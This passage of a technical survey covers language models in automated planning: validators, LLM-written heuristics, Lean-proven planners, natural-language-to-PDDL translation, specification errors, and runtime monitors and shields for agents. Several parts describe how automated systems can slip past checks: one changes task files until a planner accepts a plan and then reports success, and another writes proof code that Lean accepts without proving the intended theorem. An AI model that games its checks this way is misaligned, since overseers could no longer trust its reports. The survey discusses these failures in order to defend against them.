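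This performance takes far more memory and energy than classical planning. The classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues write that energy use differs by orders of magnitude. Their test also accepted any valid plan, however long. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal, and they know of no purely generative method that guarantees an optimal plan.

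In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that models could fail on much simpler tasks. They used text characters to draw Sokoban corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to keep walking towards the goal, pushing the box. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The main cause seems to be miscounting. If a model had a 2 percent chance of losing count at each square, it would get a 25-square corridor right about 60 percent of the time and a 100-square corridor about 13 percent of the time.

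The two sets of results are compatible. The corridor experiment used smaller or older models, limited the length of their answers, and counted a plan as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly. The models also had to read the corridor's length from a drawing, whereas a PDDL file lists every location by name. Monti and colleagues describe the corridors mainly as a sanity check and say the results may not carry over to richer domains.

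Developers have released stronger models since both experiments. The closest evidence about newer models comes from reactive synthesis, a related problem, where GPT-5.5 solved more of the competition's specifications than the best conventional solver. But even a model that solved all 360 planning tasks would not be guaranteed to solve the next one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of them, and it took a validator to tell its valid plans from its invalid ones.

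### Four ways to divide the work

The table shows what each arrangement guarantees if the planner has enough time and memory.

| What the model writes | Every returned plan is valid if | Does it always find a plan when one exists? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate plan | the validator is correct | No |
| A heuristic | the search program is correct | Yes, if there are finitely many states and the heuristic never rules out a state that can reach the goal |
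| The code that applies actions and tests the goal | the model's code is correct | Yes, if there are finitely many states and the model's code is correct |
| A program for a whole domain, with a proof | the proof checker and the translation from PDDL are correct | Yes, for every task that meets the stated conditions |

### Proposing plans for a validator to check

Kambhampati and colleagues call a system "LLM-Modulo" when a language model proposes solutions and external verifiers check them. If a plan fails, the verifier's error message goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. In the data store example, a model might propose "back-up, move, delete". The validator applies the first two actions, finds that V, a precondition of Delete, is false, and reports the error. The model's next attempt might be "back-up, verify, move, delete", which the validator accepts.

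Repeated attempts don't weaken the guarantee, because a correct validator never accepts an invalid plan. An approximate check, such as a second language model, is much less safe when attempts are repeated. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of accepting each invalid plan, independently of the others. If the planning model submits 100 invalid plans, the probability that the check accepts at least one is about 63 percent.

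A person who keeps asking the model to try again is not a good substitute either. A 2024 tutorial at ICML, a machine learning conference, compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from the people around it. Someone who already knows the answer can guide a model to it in the same way. The tutorial also suggested that language models could draft domain models and fill in specifications. A plan validator can't check that work, because it needs a domain model and a goal before it can check anything.

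This kind of loop is not complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan even when one exists. If it outputs that no plan exists, that is weak evidence without a certificate. Goebel and Zips report that o1 sometimes answered that a task had no solution. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) found that models often labeled solvable tasks unsolvable.

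Checking can still make a weak model much more useful. Monti and colleagues cite earlier work in which o1-preview solved about 10 to 12 percent of Sokoban tasks directly and about 43 percent in an LLM-Modulo system. But such a system isn't necessarily better than an ordinary planner. Mendez-Mendez studied robots that must choose both a sequence of actions and the physical details, such as where to put each box so that it touches no other. He built 16 planners in which a language model replaced part of an engineered system, and made 13,750 runs of up to five minutes each. The engineered systems were much faster, and no other method succeeded significantly more often in any domain. When the language-model planners failed, it was mostly because they ran out of time.

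Extra reasoning rarely helped. In 129 of 132 comparisons, a version of the model that answered immediately did as well as or better than one that reasoned first, allowing for chance. Within a fixed time, many quick guesses and a reliable checker worked better than a few slow guesses. The study tested only smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini). Larger ones might need fewer guesses, though each would probably take longer.

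A model can also break a task into parts and leave each part to a classical planner. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes two such systems and proves that their combined plans are valid, because they never execute the model's own plans directly. Completeness is harder to keep because it depends on the subgoals not interfering with one another. Suppose a model splits the data store's goal into "make D true" and then "make M true". The planner can solve the first part with "back-up, verify, delete", but this removes the old copy, so it can no longer move the data. The system still returns no invalid plan, but it misses the valid ones unless it tries the subgoals in another order.

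### Writing the heuristic

A model can help with the search without proposing any actions. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model a domain, two of its tasks and example heuristics for other domains, and asked it to write a heuristic in Python. They made the same request 25 times, tested the heuristics on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used it for every new task in the domain without calling the model again. All the experiments cost about 7 US dollars in model fees.

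The planner used greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest heuristic estimate. As with other forward searches, a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) also uses greedy best-first search instead of A*, because a heuristic from a language model may not be admissible.

If the planner discards states with infinite estimates, the heuristic could still make it miss a plan. Corrêa and colleagues asked the model for a finite estimate wherever the goal is reachable, but the code it writes may not comply. LeanPlan's method is safer because the model must also prove certain properties of its heuristic. Soundness also depends on the heuristic doing nothing except returning a number. Python doesn't enforce this, and faulty code could in principle change the planner's data, so it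 is still worth running a validator on the finished plan.

The Python planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with the heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote, and 243 with h^FF, a standard heuristic based on relaxed plans. R1's heuristics made up for the planner's slowness. Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, solved at most 324 tasks with any of six standard heuristics. It solved 371 with a heuristic that conventional machine learning had produced for each domain.

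The gains were uneven across domains. R1's heuristic solved 70 of the 90 spanner tasks, while each standard heuristic solved 30. It solved only 4 of the 90 floor-tile tasks, while h^FF solved 10. About one in twelve of R1's candidate heuristics crashed on every training task, but this did little harm because the selection process discarded them.

### Writing the search components

A search program needs code that finds the applicable actions and computes the resulting states, and code that tests for the goal. Michael Katz and colleagues had a language model write both in Python, then used them in a standard search, such as breadth-first search. Corrêa and colleagues explain that this method is sound and complete when the model's code is correct, and that it takes far less computation than asking a model for every plan. When the code is wrong, a person has to give feedback.

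Mistakes in this code can change which plans the search returns. Suppose the model's code for the data store leaves out Delete's precondition V. The search will return "move, delete", and the soundness proof will still apply, but to incorrect definitions of the actions. If the goal test checks D but not M, the search will return "back-up, verify, delete" and the data will never reach its new location. If the code leaves out Verify, the search will end without a plan even though one exists.

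If someone has also written the task in PDDL, a validator can catch the two invalid plans, but not the false claim that no plan exists. Without a separate description of the task, there is nothing to compare the code with.

Monti and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave GPT-5-mini a planner. People had written and checked the PDDL domain, so the model only had to describe each corridor as a PDDL problem. This improved accuracy modestly. Syntax errors occurred only 7 times in 320 runs. Most of the other failures came from well-formed problems that didn't match the drawing, often because the model had miscounted the squares, so the planner returned a correct plan for a corridor that differed from the one drawn.

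### Programs that solve every task in a domain

Some domains have a strategy that works for every task. In the spanner domain, the worker can pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then tighten each nut with a different one. Generalised planning looks for such strategies. The result can be a program that takes any task in the domain and returns a plan, usually without searching.

Language models can write these programs. In work published earlier in 2026, Katharina Stein and others used models to write Python programs that solved every test task in 14 domains. A domain usually has infinitely many tasks, so passing a finite set of tests doesn't show that a program always works. The researchers had to work through the proofs by hand. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein and colleagues have the model write the proof as well, and Lean checks it. Green called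 this verifying a program, which means showing that R(x, g(x)) holds for every input x.

As an example of such a proof, suppose the data store contains any number of files, each with its own four facts and four actions. A simple program goes through the list and outputs "back-up, verify, move, delete" for each file. The proof shows by induction, for a store of any size, that once the program has processed the first *k* files, their data is in the new location, their old copies are gone, and the other files are untouched. An action on one file doesn't change the facts about any other, so the next four actions are applicable and the claim also holds for *k* + 1 files.

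The proof assumes that every file starts with its old copy in place. If an old copy is already missing, the program begins with a Back-up that isn't applicable. If that file's data was also never moved, no program can reach the goal.

### From PDDL to Lean

Stein and colleagues translate a PDDL domain into Lean with a Python program that uses no language model. The program numbers the objects and turns each type of fact into a function that returns true or false. In the data store, "deleted(3)" would be true if the old copy of file 3 were gone. Each action template becomes two functions, one that tests its precondition and one that computes its effect. In a goal, a fact can be true, false or "none", where "none" means the goal doesn't constrain that fact.

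For a whole plan, the function ValidPlan states that every action is applicable when its turn comes, and the function runPlan computes the final state. Because runPlan applies actions without checking their preconditions, a plan that ends in a goal state is correct only if it also satisfies ValidPlan.

The translation has to preserve the meaning of the task. Stein and colleagues argue that applying an action in PDDL and then translating the new state gives the same Lean state as translating the old state and then applying the action in Lean. By induction, the same is true of whole plans, so a plan that works in Lean also works in PDDL. Lean doesn't check this argument or the Python program, so users have to trust both. The translator accepts only part of PDDL. For example, it doesn't support action costs or conditions that contain "or".

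If *solve* is the program that the model wrote, the theorem it has to prove says that for every initial state s and goal g:

ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) → ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g)

The theorem guarantees that if the initial state and the goal meet the stated conditions, each action in the program's plan is applicable when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Stein and colleagues call such a program "complete". The program is also sound on those tasks, because every plan it returns for them is valid. The theorem covers the rule "delete only if V", since V is a precondition of Delete, but the rule "delete only after notifying" would again need the extra fact N.

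### Writing and checking the proof

The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first writes the program in Lean from a description of the strategy. The system runs the program on six small tasks and checks the plans with VAL. If Lean rejects the code or VAL rejects a plan, the model gets the error message and tries again. The model needed one attempt for ten of the 13 domains and two for the other three.

The model then writes the proof. It receives simple facts generated by another program, such as that walking doesn't change what the worker is carrying. Lean's kernel checks the result, and the model can revise a rejected proof up to six times. This worked in seven domains. In the other six, the model's output was a statement that the proof was too complex to write all at once.

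For those six domains, Stein and colleagues asked the model for a proof sketch, which lists the intermediate results the proof needs and can leave some unproved at first. Lean checks the parts one at a time, and the model repairs a faulty part while keeping those Lean has already accepted. The system accepts the whole proof only when no gaps remain. This method produced proofs for blocks, gold mining, lifts, rovers and spanners, but not for Transport, in which vehicles deliver packages.

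The total was therefore 13 programs and 12 proofs. Each successful run took 9 to 54 minutes, most of it spent on the proof. The program for Transport solved every task in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 competition, so it may well be correct, but nobody has proved that it is. Earlier automatic proofs of this kind had succeeded only in very simple cases, such as clearing a single block or delivering packages with one vehicle.

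A language model may produce code that Lean accepts but that doesn't prove the intended theorem. Stein and colleagues guard against three ways in which this could happen:

- The code could change the theorem, either by adding assumptions or by redefining the notation so that the same words mean something easier. The system rejects custom notation and macros, and checks that the final code contains the theorem exactly as the researchers wrote it.
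- The proof could depend on a new axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. The system allows only Lean's standard axioms.
- The code could bypass the kernel, for example through a bug in the way Lean compiles a file piece by piece. The system rebuilds the complete code from scratch and runs a separate checker on it.

With these checks in place, users still have to read the conditions in the theorem, but they don't have to trust the model or read the proof.

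### What people had to supply

People wrote the conditions on valid tasks because PDDL cannot express them. In the spanner domain, for example, the conditions require a path without loops and at least as many spanners as nuts. The team worked out the conditions from the programs that generate benchmark tasks, from example tasks and from the domain definitions. It left out two other domains because it is difficult to state which of their tasks are solvable.

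People also wrote the invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the agent does, such as that every nut is either loose or tight. The model has to prove that each action preserves the invariants, and the proof would fail in Lean if an action could break one. But the invariants also help define a valid initial state, so one that is too strong could pass this test and still exclude tasks the user wanted the program to solve.

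The strategies also came from the earlier Python work. The team checked them, revised them where necessary, and gave them to the model in writing. In every domain except Rovers, researchers had already proved by hand that the earlier programs solved every task. The experiment therefore shows that a model can turn a known strategy into a program with a proof that Lean accepts, but it doesn't test whether a model can find a new strategy and prove it correct. The team left out a domain called Beluga because language models struggle to find a general plan for it. Other domains may have no simple strategy. Corrêa and colleagues give Sokoban as an example and recommend search with a good heuristic for such domains.

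Badly written conditions can also make the theorem trivial, just as contradictory assumptions do in reactive synthesis. If the data store's conditions required every file both to have its old copy in place and to be deleted, only a store with no files would meet them. Lean would then accept a proof for a program that always returns the empty plan. A user can detect this mistake by checking that a few real tasks meet the conditions.

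## How often are the model and the specification themselves wrong?

A validator checks a plan against a planning task, so it can't detect a mistake in the task itself. A certificate checker or proof assistant that works from the same task files can't either. People and language models both make mistakes when they write those files.

### Four kinds of error

Each of these mistakes could harm the data store's owner even though every plan is valid:

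- **An action's effects are wrong.** In the model, Move changes nothing except M. Suppose the real storage system also erases existing backups after every move. The plan "back-up, verify, move, delete" then leaves one copy of the data, while the model predicts two.
- **A relevant fact is missing.** The payroll program still reads from the old location. No fact in the model represents this, so no rule can mention it, and deleting the old copy stops the payroll.
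- **A rule is encoded wrongly.** The owner wants a verified backup before any deletion, but someone makes B a precondition of Delete when it should be V. The agent can now delete the old copy as soon as any backup exists.
- **A rule was never written.** The owner expects a message before any deletion, but nobody has put this in the specification.

The table shows which methods could find each error.

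| Error | Validator | Simulator | Check during execution | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect | No | Yes, if its builders didn't copy the effects from the model | Yes, if the agent observes the affected fact, though perhaps too late | Yes, if the reviewer knows how the system behaves |
| Missing fact | No | Only if the simulator includes the fact | Rarely, because the agent doesn't look for it | Yes, if the reviewer knows the fact matters |
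| Wrongly encoded rule | No | Only if someone watches the run and objects | No, if the check uses the same formula | Yes, especially with example runs |
| Unwritten rule | No | Only if someone watches the run and objects | No | Only if the reviewer thinks of the rule |

A mistake that makes the task too restrictive is much easier to notice than one that makes it too permissive. If Delete has a precondition that no action can achieve, for example, the planner finds no plan and somebody investigates. When the task is too permissive, the planner returns a plan and nothing seems to be wrong.

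### Why optimisation makes omissions worse

Suppose the specification omits a rule r. Let c be the minimum cost of a valid plan, and cᵣ the minimum cost of a valid plan that keeps r. The valid plans that keep r are a subset of all valid plans, so c ≤ cᵣ. If c < cᵣ, every optimal plan breaks r, because any valid plan that keeps r costs at least cᵣ.

This happens whenever keeping the rule takes extra work, as it often does with safety rules, because checking, copying and waiting all take time. Without the deletion rule, the shortest plan for the data store has two actions, while the shortest plan that verifies a backup before deleting has four. Eight valid plans use no action more than once. A random choice among them would keep the unwritten rule three times in eight, but a planner that minimises the number of actions would never keep it.

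Optimisation also makes errors in the modelled effects of actions more harmful. Suppose the agent can verify a backup by comparing file sizes, which takes a minute, or by comparing the contents, which takes an hour. If both actions make V true in the model, a planner that minimises time will always compare sizes, which misses any corruption that leaves the size unchanged. In general, the planner favours actions that look better in the model than they are in reality. A better planner doesn't help, because it is more likely to find a shortcut that a weaker one would miss.

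### How well do language models write PDDL?

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can turn an English description into a PDDL problem. The models received a correct domain file and had to write only the objects, the initial state and the goal. The three domains involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

Comparing the text of two PDDL files isn't enough, because different files can describe the same task. In the data store with the deletion rule, for example, the goals "M and D" and "B, V, M and D" are equivalent, since every reachable state that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Without the rule they are different goals. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm therefore compares a generated file with a reference file in three steps:

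1. It turns each initial state and each goal into a graph, with nodes for the objects and facts and edges that connect each fact to its objects.
2. It adds to each goal all the facts that are true in every reachable goal state.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the two files' graphs identical.

If the description leaves the choice of objects open, as in "build a tower of three blocks", the algorithm matches the initial states and the goals separately. The algorithm provably gives the right answer under the paper's definition of equivalence. The second step needs special code for each domain, so the benchmark covers only three.

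Of the files GPT-4o wrote, a parser could read 96.1 percent and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent were equivalent to the reference. The highest equivalence rate, 34.2 percent, came from Gemma 2 27B after the researchers trained it further on the benchmark's examples. These rates are low partly because of a formal mistake, in which the models often added object types to domains that don't use them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types.

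The results are also old. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cites the range from 24.8 to 34.2 percent as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, although it rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as very low. Newer models do far better on the same kind of problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback after a failure. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL accepted, and passed review by a language model. They then compared the results with reference files that the models had not seen. The table gives the results for prompts with one worked example.

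| Model | Planetarium: equivalent to the reference | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: same structure as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

PDDL 2.1 is a version of the language with numbers and durations. The comparison in the last column is strict, and a file can differ from the reference in structure but describe the same task, so the low figures don't show that most of those files were wrong. Some differences do matter, and common errors included leaving out the quantity to minimise and not setting initial values.

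The Planetarium results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Each run covered about 60 problems, while the original test set had almost 16,000, and the new problems were generally smaller. A model that gets all 60 right could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5 percent, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about 1 time in 20. Rosa and colleagues also note that much of their benchmark text is close in structure to PDDL, unlike most people's instructions.

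In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used more realistic text but asked models to translate only the goal. Employees of Filuta AI, where the researchers work, wrote 90 goals in the kind of informal English a video game tester might use. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. Six models released in 2025 each translated between 92 and 96 percent of the goals correctly.

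Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the given domain, so the models should have refused them. Each model still wrote a PDDL goal for between two and four of these 45. A fact missing from the domain can therefore lead to a wrong goal. For example, if the data store's owner asks the agent to move the data without disrupting payroll, a model might write "M and D", which is a valid goal for a request that doesn't mention payroll. Models made many more of these errors with an earlier version of the prompt that had no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

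### Using planner feedback to repair a task

When a planner can't solve a generated task, its error messages can help the language model fix the task. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps small open models on 1,000 problems from 13 domains. Each model was tested as released, after training on examples, and after training with up to five rounds of feedback. The table shows how many of the files that parsed were solvable.

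| Model | As released | After training | After training, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For the first three models, almost all of the improvement came from training. For GPT-OSS 20B, training made the results worse and feedback only restored them.

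Other systems divide the repair work among several specialised prompts, called agents. In La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues' *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a language model writes both the domain and the problem, then chooses which agent should fix them next, for example one for syntax or one for missing constraints. The process is limited to four rounds. On four sets of tasks from PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark, GPT-5.4 solved between 7 and 49 percent by writing plans directly. With the agents, it solved 90 percent of one set and all of the other three. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent without the agents, and adding them made no difference.

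The agents also gave GPT-5.4 no clear advantage on three scheduling tasks. Its success rate rose from 82.9 to 85.3 percent for calendars, but fell from 85.3 to 81.3 percent for meetings and from 5.3 to 3.3 percent for trips. The benchmark was partly at fault, because its trip answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while the GPT-5 models that the researchers examined counted it only in the departure city. The scoring was also unreliable, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each plan with the reference answer. When it scored the same plans three times, the success rate on one task varied by 12 percentage points.

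### Why a solvable task may be the wrong task

Planner feedback works well for finding mistakes that make a task too restrictive. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model leaves out a road between two places in a delivery task. The truck can't move, the planner reports that the task is unsolvable, and the model adds the road. But if the model adds a road that doesn't exist, the planner returns a plan that uses it. VAL accepts the plan, so the repair process never starts.

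Repair can introduce this kind of mistake. If the data store's owner forbids backups to save storage, her two rules conflict, and the task should have no solution. A system that keeps editing the files until the planner finds a plan could remove V from Delete's preconditions and report success. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark can't reveal this problem because they kept only tasks that a planner could solve.

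*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small trained model chooses among 21 repair agents. The system stops making repairs once a validator accepts a plan, but the validator checks that plan against PDDL files that the system wrote itself. One of the agents removes facts from the initial state, and another lets facts apply to more types of object. Either change can be legitimate, but it can also make a task solvable by changing its meaning.

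Rosa and colleagues measured this kind of drift. On 60 problems about depots, deliveries and satellites, 66.7 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts had the same structure as the reference. After repair, only 56.7 percent did, although slightly more files were accepted. Their language-model critic, meant to catch changes of meaning, agreed with a manual check in only 13 of 24 cases. The critic accepted 12 files, three of which didn't match the description, and rejected eight that did.

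### Translating rules into temporal logic

Temporal rules are short, but a small difference in the formula can change which plans they allow. Dantas and colleagues report that translation into LTL was 86.11 percent accurate when a person could resolve ambiguities during the process, and 44.4 percent accurate without that help.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked language models to translate English descriptions of plans into a state model and an LTL formula. They then used a model checker to test whether each plan was valid. With GPT-5, 6.9 percent of the translations were unusable, and the checker's verdict was right for 95.9 percent of the rest. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6 percent of the time. Translation errors more than cancelled out the benefit of using a reliable model checker. Some of GPT-5's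 state models also passed the check without fully reflecting the intent of the plan. The formulas in this experiment only required the goal to become true eventually, so more complicated rules could well be harder to translate.

Small error rates add up when a system has many rules. Suppose a translator encodes each rule correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that a set of 24 rules is entirely correct is then 0.98²⁴, or about 0.62. For 41 rules it is about 0.44. To have a 95 percent chance of getting all 24 rules right, the translator would need to encode each one correctly with probability of about 0.998. Real errors are probably not independent, since someone who misunderstands the word "before" may get every rule that uses it wrong. Such clustering makes an entirely correct set more likely than these figures suggest. The calculation also doesn't account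 for rules missing from the specification.

### Reviewing and testing the specification

Suppose the owner asks the agent to "verify the backup before deleting". Delete has no precondition about V, so the formula alone has to enforce the rule. Three people might encode it in three ways:

| Run | What the owner wants | □(D → V) | (¬D) U V | ◇V ∧ ◇D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| back-up, verify, move, delete | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
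| move | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| back-up, move, delete, verify | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| back-up, verify (passes), verify again (fails), move, delete | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

All three formulas are right about the ordinary plan. Only □(D → V) is right about every run.

One way to find such mistakes is back-translation, in which a program turns the formula into English for the owner to read. The formula ◇V ∧ ◇D becomes "at some point the backup is verified, and at some point the old copy is deleted", and the owner may notice that this leaves out the order. But (¬D) U V becomes "the old copy is not deleted until the backup has been verified", which sounds like what she asked for. Few readers would realise that it allows deletion after a later verification has failed.

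Language models can already write readable descriptions of PDDL. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used GPT-5 to turn PDDL tasks into English briefs, which state conditions as precisely as "strictly less than its capacity". However, a model may describe the rule the author intended instead of the one in the file, which would hide the error. Jiang and colleagues produced their English descriptions from fixed templates, which avoid this problem but make the text stilted. Rosa and colleagues mention explaining the PDDL to the user as a possible next step but have not tested it.

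Test scenarios are more precise. The owner labels a few runs as allowed or forbidden, as in the table, and a program checks that the formula agrees. The runs also help her decide what she wants, because judging an example is easier than reading a formula. But the tests catch only the errors that the chosen runs expose. If she had never thought of a second verification, (¬D) U V would have failed only on the run with a move and no deletion. The tests reveal a missing rule only if somebody includes a run that breaks it.

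A solver can also detect, without the owner's help, rules that contradict each other or have no effect. For example, the rule □(E → V) forbids nothing if no action ever makes E true. A planner can discover this by looking for a plan that makes E true and proving that none exists. But a specification can be consistent and still be wrong, as in the first version of the data store, which had no rules that could contradict each other.

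### Learning the model from data

Engineers can also learn the effects of actions from logs of past runs. A cautious method looks at every logged state in which someone took a particular action. If a fact has the same truth value in all those states, the method makes that value a precondition of the action. It takes the action's effects to be the changes that appear in the log.

Every plan that is valid in the learned model also works in reality if each action has a single outcome, its true preconditions and effects are simple lists of facts, and the log records every relevant fact. The true preconditions held each time the action was logged, so the learned preconditions include them all. If an effect never appears as a change in the log, the fact must already have had its new value every time the action was taken. The method has therefore made that value a precondition, and the learned model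 still predicts the next state correctly. However, a short log produces many unnecessary preconditions, so the planner may miss plans that would have worked.

Real logs often fail these conditions. If Verify succeeded in all 200 logged runs, it always succeeds in the learned model, but a failure rate of 1.5 percent would still produce such a log about one time in 20. A log also records what people did, which may differ from what they were allowed to do. If careful staff always verified before deleting, V becomes a precondition of Delete. A single deletion of the old copy without a verified backup removes that precondition. Learning from logs can correct wrong effects in the model, but the owner still has to write the rules.

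### Detecting errors during execution

An agent can also compare each state it observes with the state the model predicted, γ(s, a). Suppose the model treats Verify as certain to succeed. The agent runs Verify in {B} and expects {B, V}, but observes that the backup is gone. It can then stop before Delete. The same comparison after a deletion would come too late, so it is most useful just before an irreversible action.

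This method can't detect changes that the agent doesn't observe. If Move silently corrupts the data, and the agent checks only that the files exist in the new location, the observed state matches the prediction. The agent would also see no mismatch when the payroll program stopped, because the model has no fact about it. When the agent does find a mismatch, the cause could be a wrong effect in the model, a faulty sensor or another program that changed the data in the meantime.

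If repeated runs confirm that the model is wrong, engineers can repair it, for example by adding the failed outcome to Verify, and then run the planner again.

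## Can a verified plan keep a learned agent within its rules?

A proof that a plan is valid covers only the runs that follow the plan. Suppose a planner gives a language-model agent the plan "back up, verify, move, delete", and the agent deletes the old copy straight after the backup. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a different sequence of actions, so it doesn't guarantee that the data is safe.

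Learned agents sometimes have good reasons to leave a plan. A customer may change her mind halfway through a booking, or a tool may return an error that the plan doesn't cover. Engineers who want a guarantee without losing this flexibility can use a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and can block it. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. They cite a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

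### Shields

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with the agent adjusting its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent may break important rules while learning, and a high reward doesn't prove that it has stopped breaking them. Roderick Bloem and others had proposed attaching a synthesised program, called a shield, to a system to enforce safety rules while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to learning agents.

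They combine the automaton for the safety rules with a rough, finite model of the environment and treat the result as a game. The elimination procedure from nondeterministic planning then gives the set W of states from which the agent can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does. In each state *s* of W, the shield allows these actions:

{a : every possible outcome of a in s is in W}

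Every state in W has at least one such action, so a run that starts in W never gets stuck and never breaks a rule. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so nobody has to analyse what it has learned.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save energy, but nobody has modelled how energy use depends on the water level. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow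 before the agent was allowed to close it.

### A shield for the data store

Suppose the storage system accepts Delete whenever the old copy exists, so only a monitor can enforce the rule "delete only if V". The owner also wants the agent to finish the job. She can express part of this as a safety rule that the agent must never enter a state from which the goal is unreachable. The table compares a shield that enforces both rules with a monitor that checks only whether the next action breaks the deletion rule.

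| State before Delete | Monitor for the deletion rule | Shield that also keeps the goal reachable |
|---|---|---|
| No verified backup | Blocks Delete | Blocks Delete |
| Verified backup, data not yet moved | Allows Delete | Blocks Delete |
| Verified backup, data moved | Allows Delete | Allows Delete |

The two programs differ only in the second row. Deleting there breaks no rule about backups, but the agent can't move the data afterwards. The shield therefore blocks deleting before moving, although the owner never wrote that rule. If Verify can fail and destroy the backup, the shield also stops the agent from verifying again after the deletion. A precondition on Delete can't do this. A shield enforces only safety rules, so the reward still has to give the agent a reason to finish.

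### Training with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can come before the agent and give it a list of allowed actions, or come after the agent and replace unsafe choices with safe ones. The replacement version also works with an already trained agent, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a shield replaces an agent's action during training, the trainer must decide what the agent should learn from it. Suppose the agent chooses Delete too early and the shield substitutes Move. The trainer can punish the choice of Delete, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never makes it. Or the trainer can credit Delete with the reward that Move earned, which may teach the agent that choosing Delete is a good way to move the data. An agent that behaved perfectly with a shield may therefore be unsafe without one, so Alshiekh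 and colleagues require the shield to stay in place after training in both cases.

### What a shield assumes

The model behind the shield must include everything the environment can do. It doesn't need probabilities or exact dynamics, and it can leave out details that don't affect the rules. The tank game, for example, has only 602 states. But if water entered at 3 litres per second, a rate the model doesn't include, the shield could let the tank overflow.

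Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far. A vaguer model therefore leads to more blocking. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was between 1 and 10 litres per second, the shield would have to keep the valve shut at much lower levels.

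Even a finite model can be too large to search completely. In *Guess and then Check*, Gu, Moezkarimi and Sirjani first look for a controller that works against some of the environment's moves, then check it against all of them. In a preliminary experiment with two robots on a factory floor with slippery patches, this method explored far fewer states than the model contained. They point out that learning from random simulations alone would avoid the large search but give up the guarantee.

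Some risks can't be ruled out. If one in a thousand backups is corrupt despite being verified, no deletion is certain to be safe, so a strict shield would block every deletion. Later research, such as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), addresses guarantees that hold with a given probability. Limiting each action's risk separately isn't enough, because small risks add up over many deletions.

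### Soteria: rules for agents that use tools

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions in other programs that, for example, look up or cancel a flight reservation. Nobody has a complete model of the customers and databases behind these tools. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies a plan before such an agent acts, then monitors every tool call.

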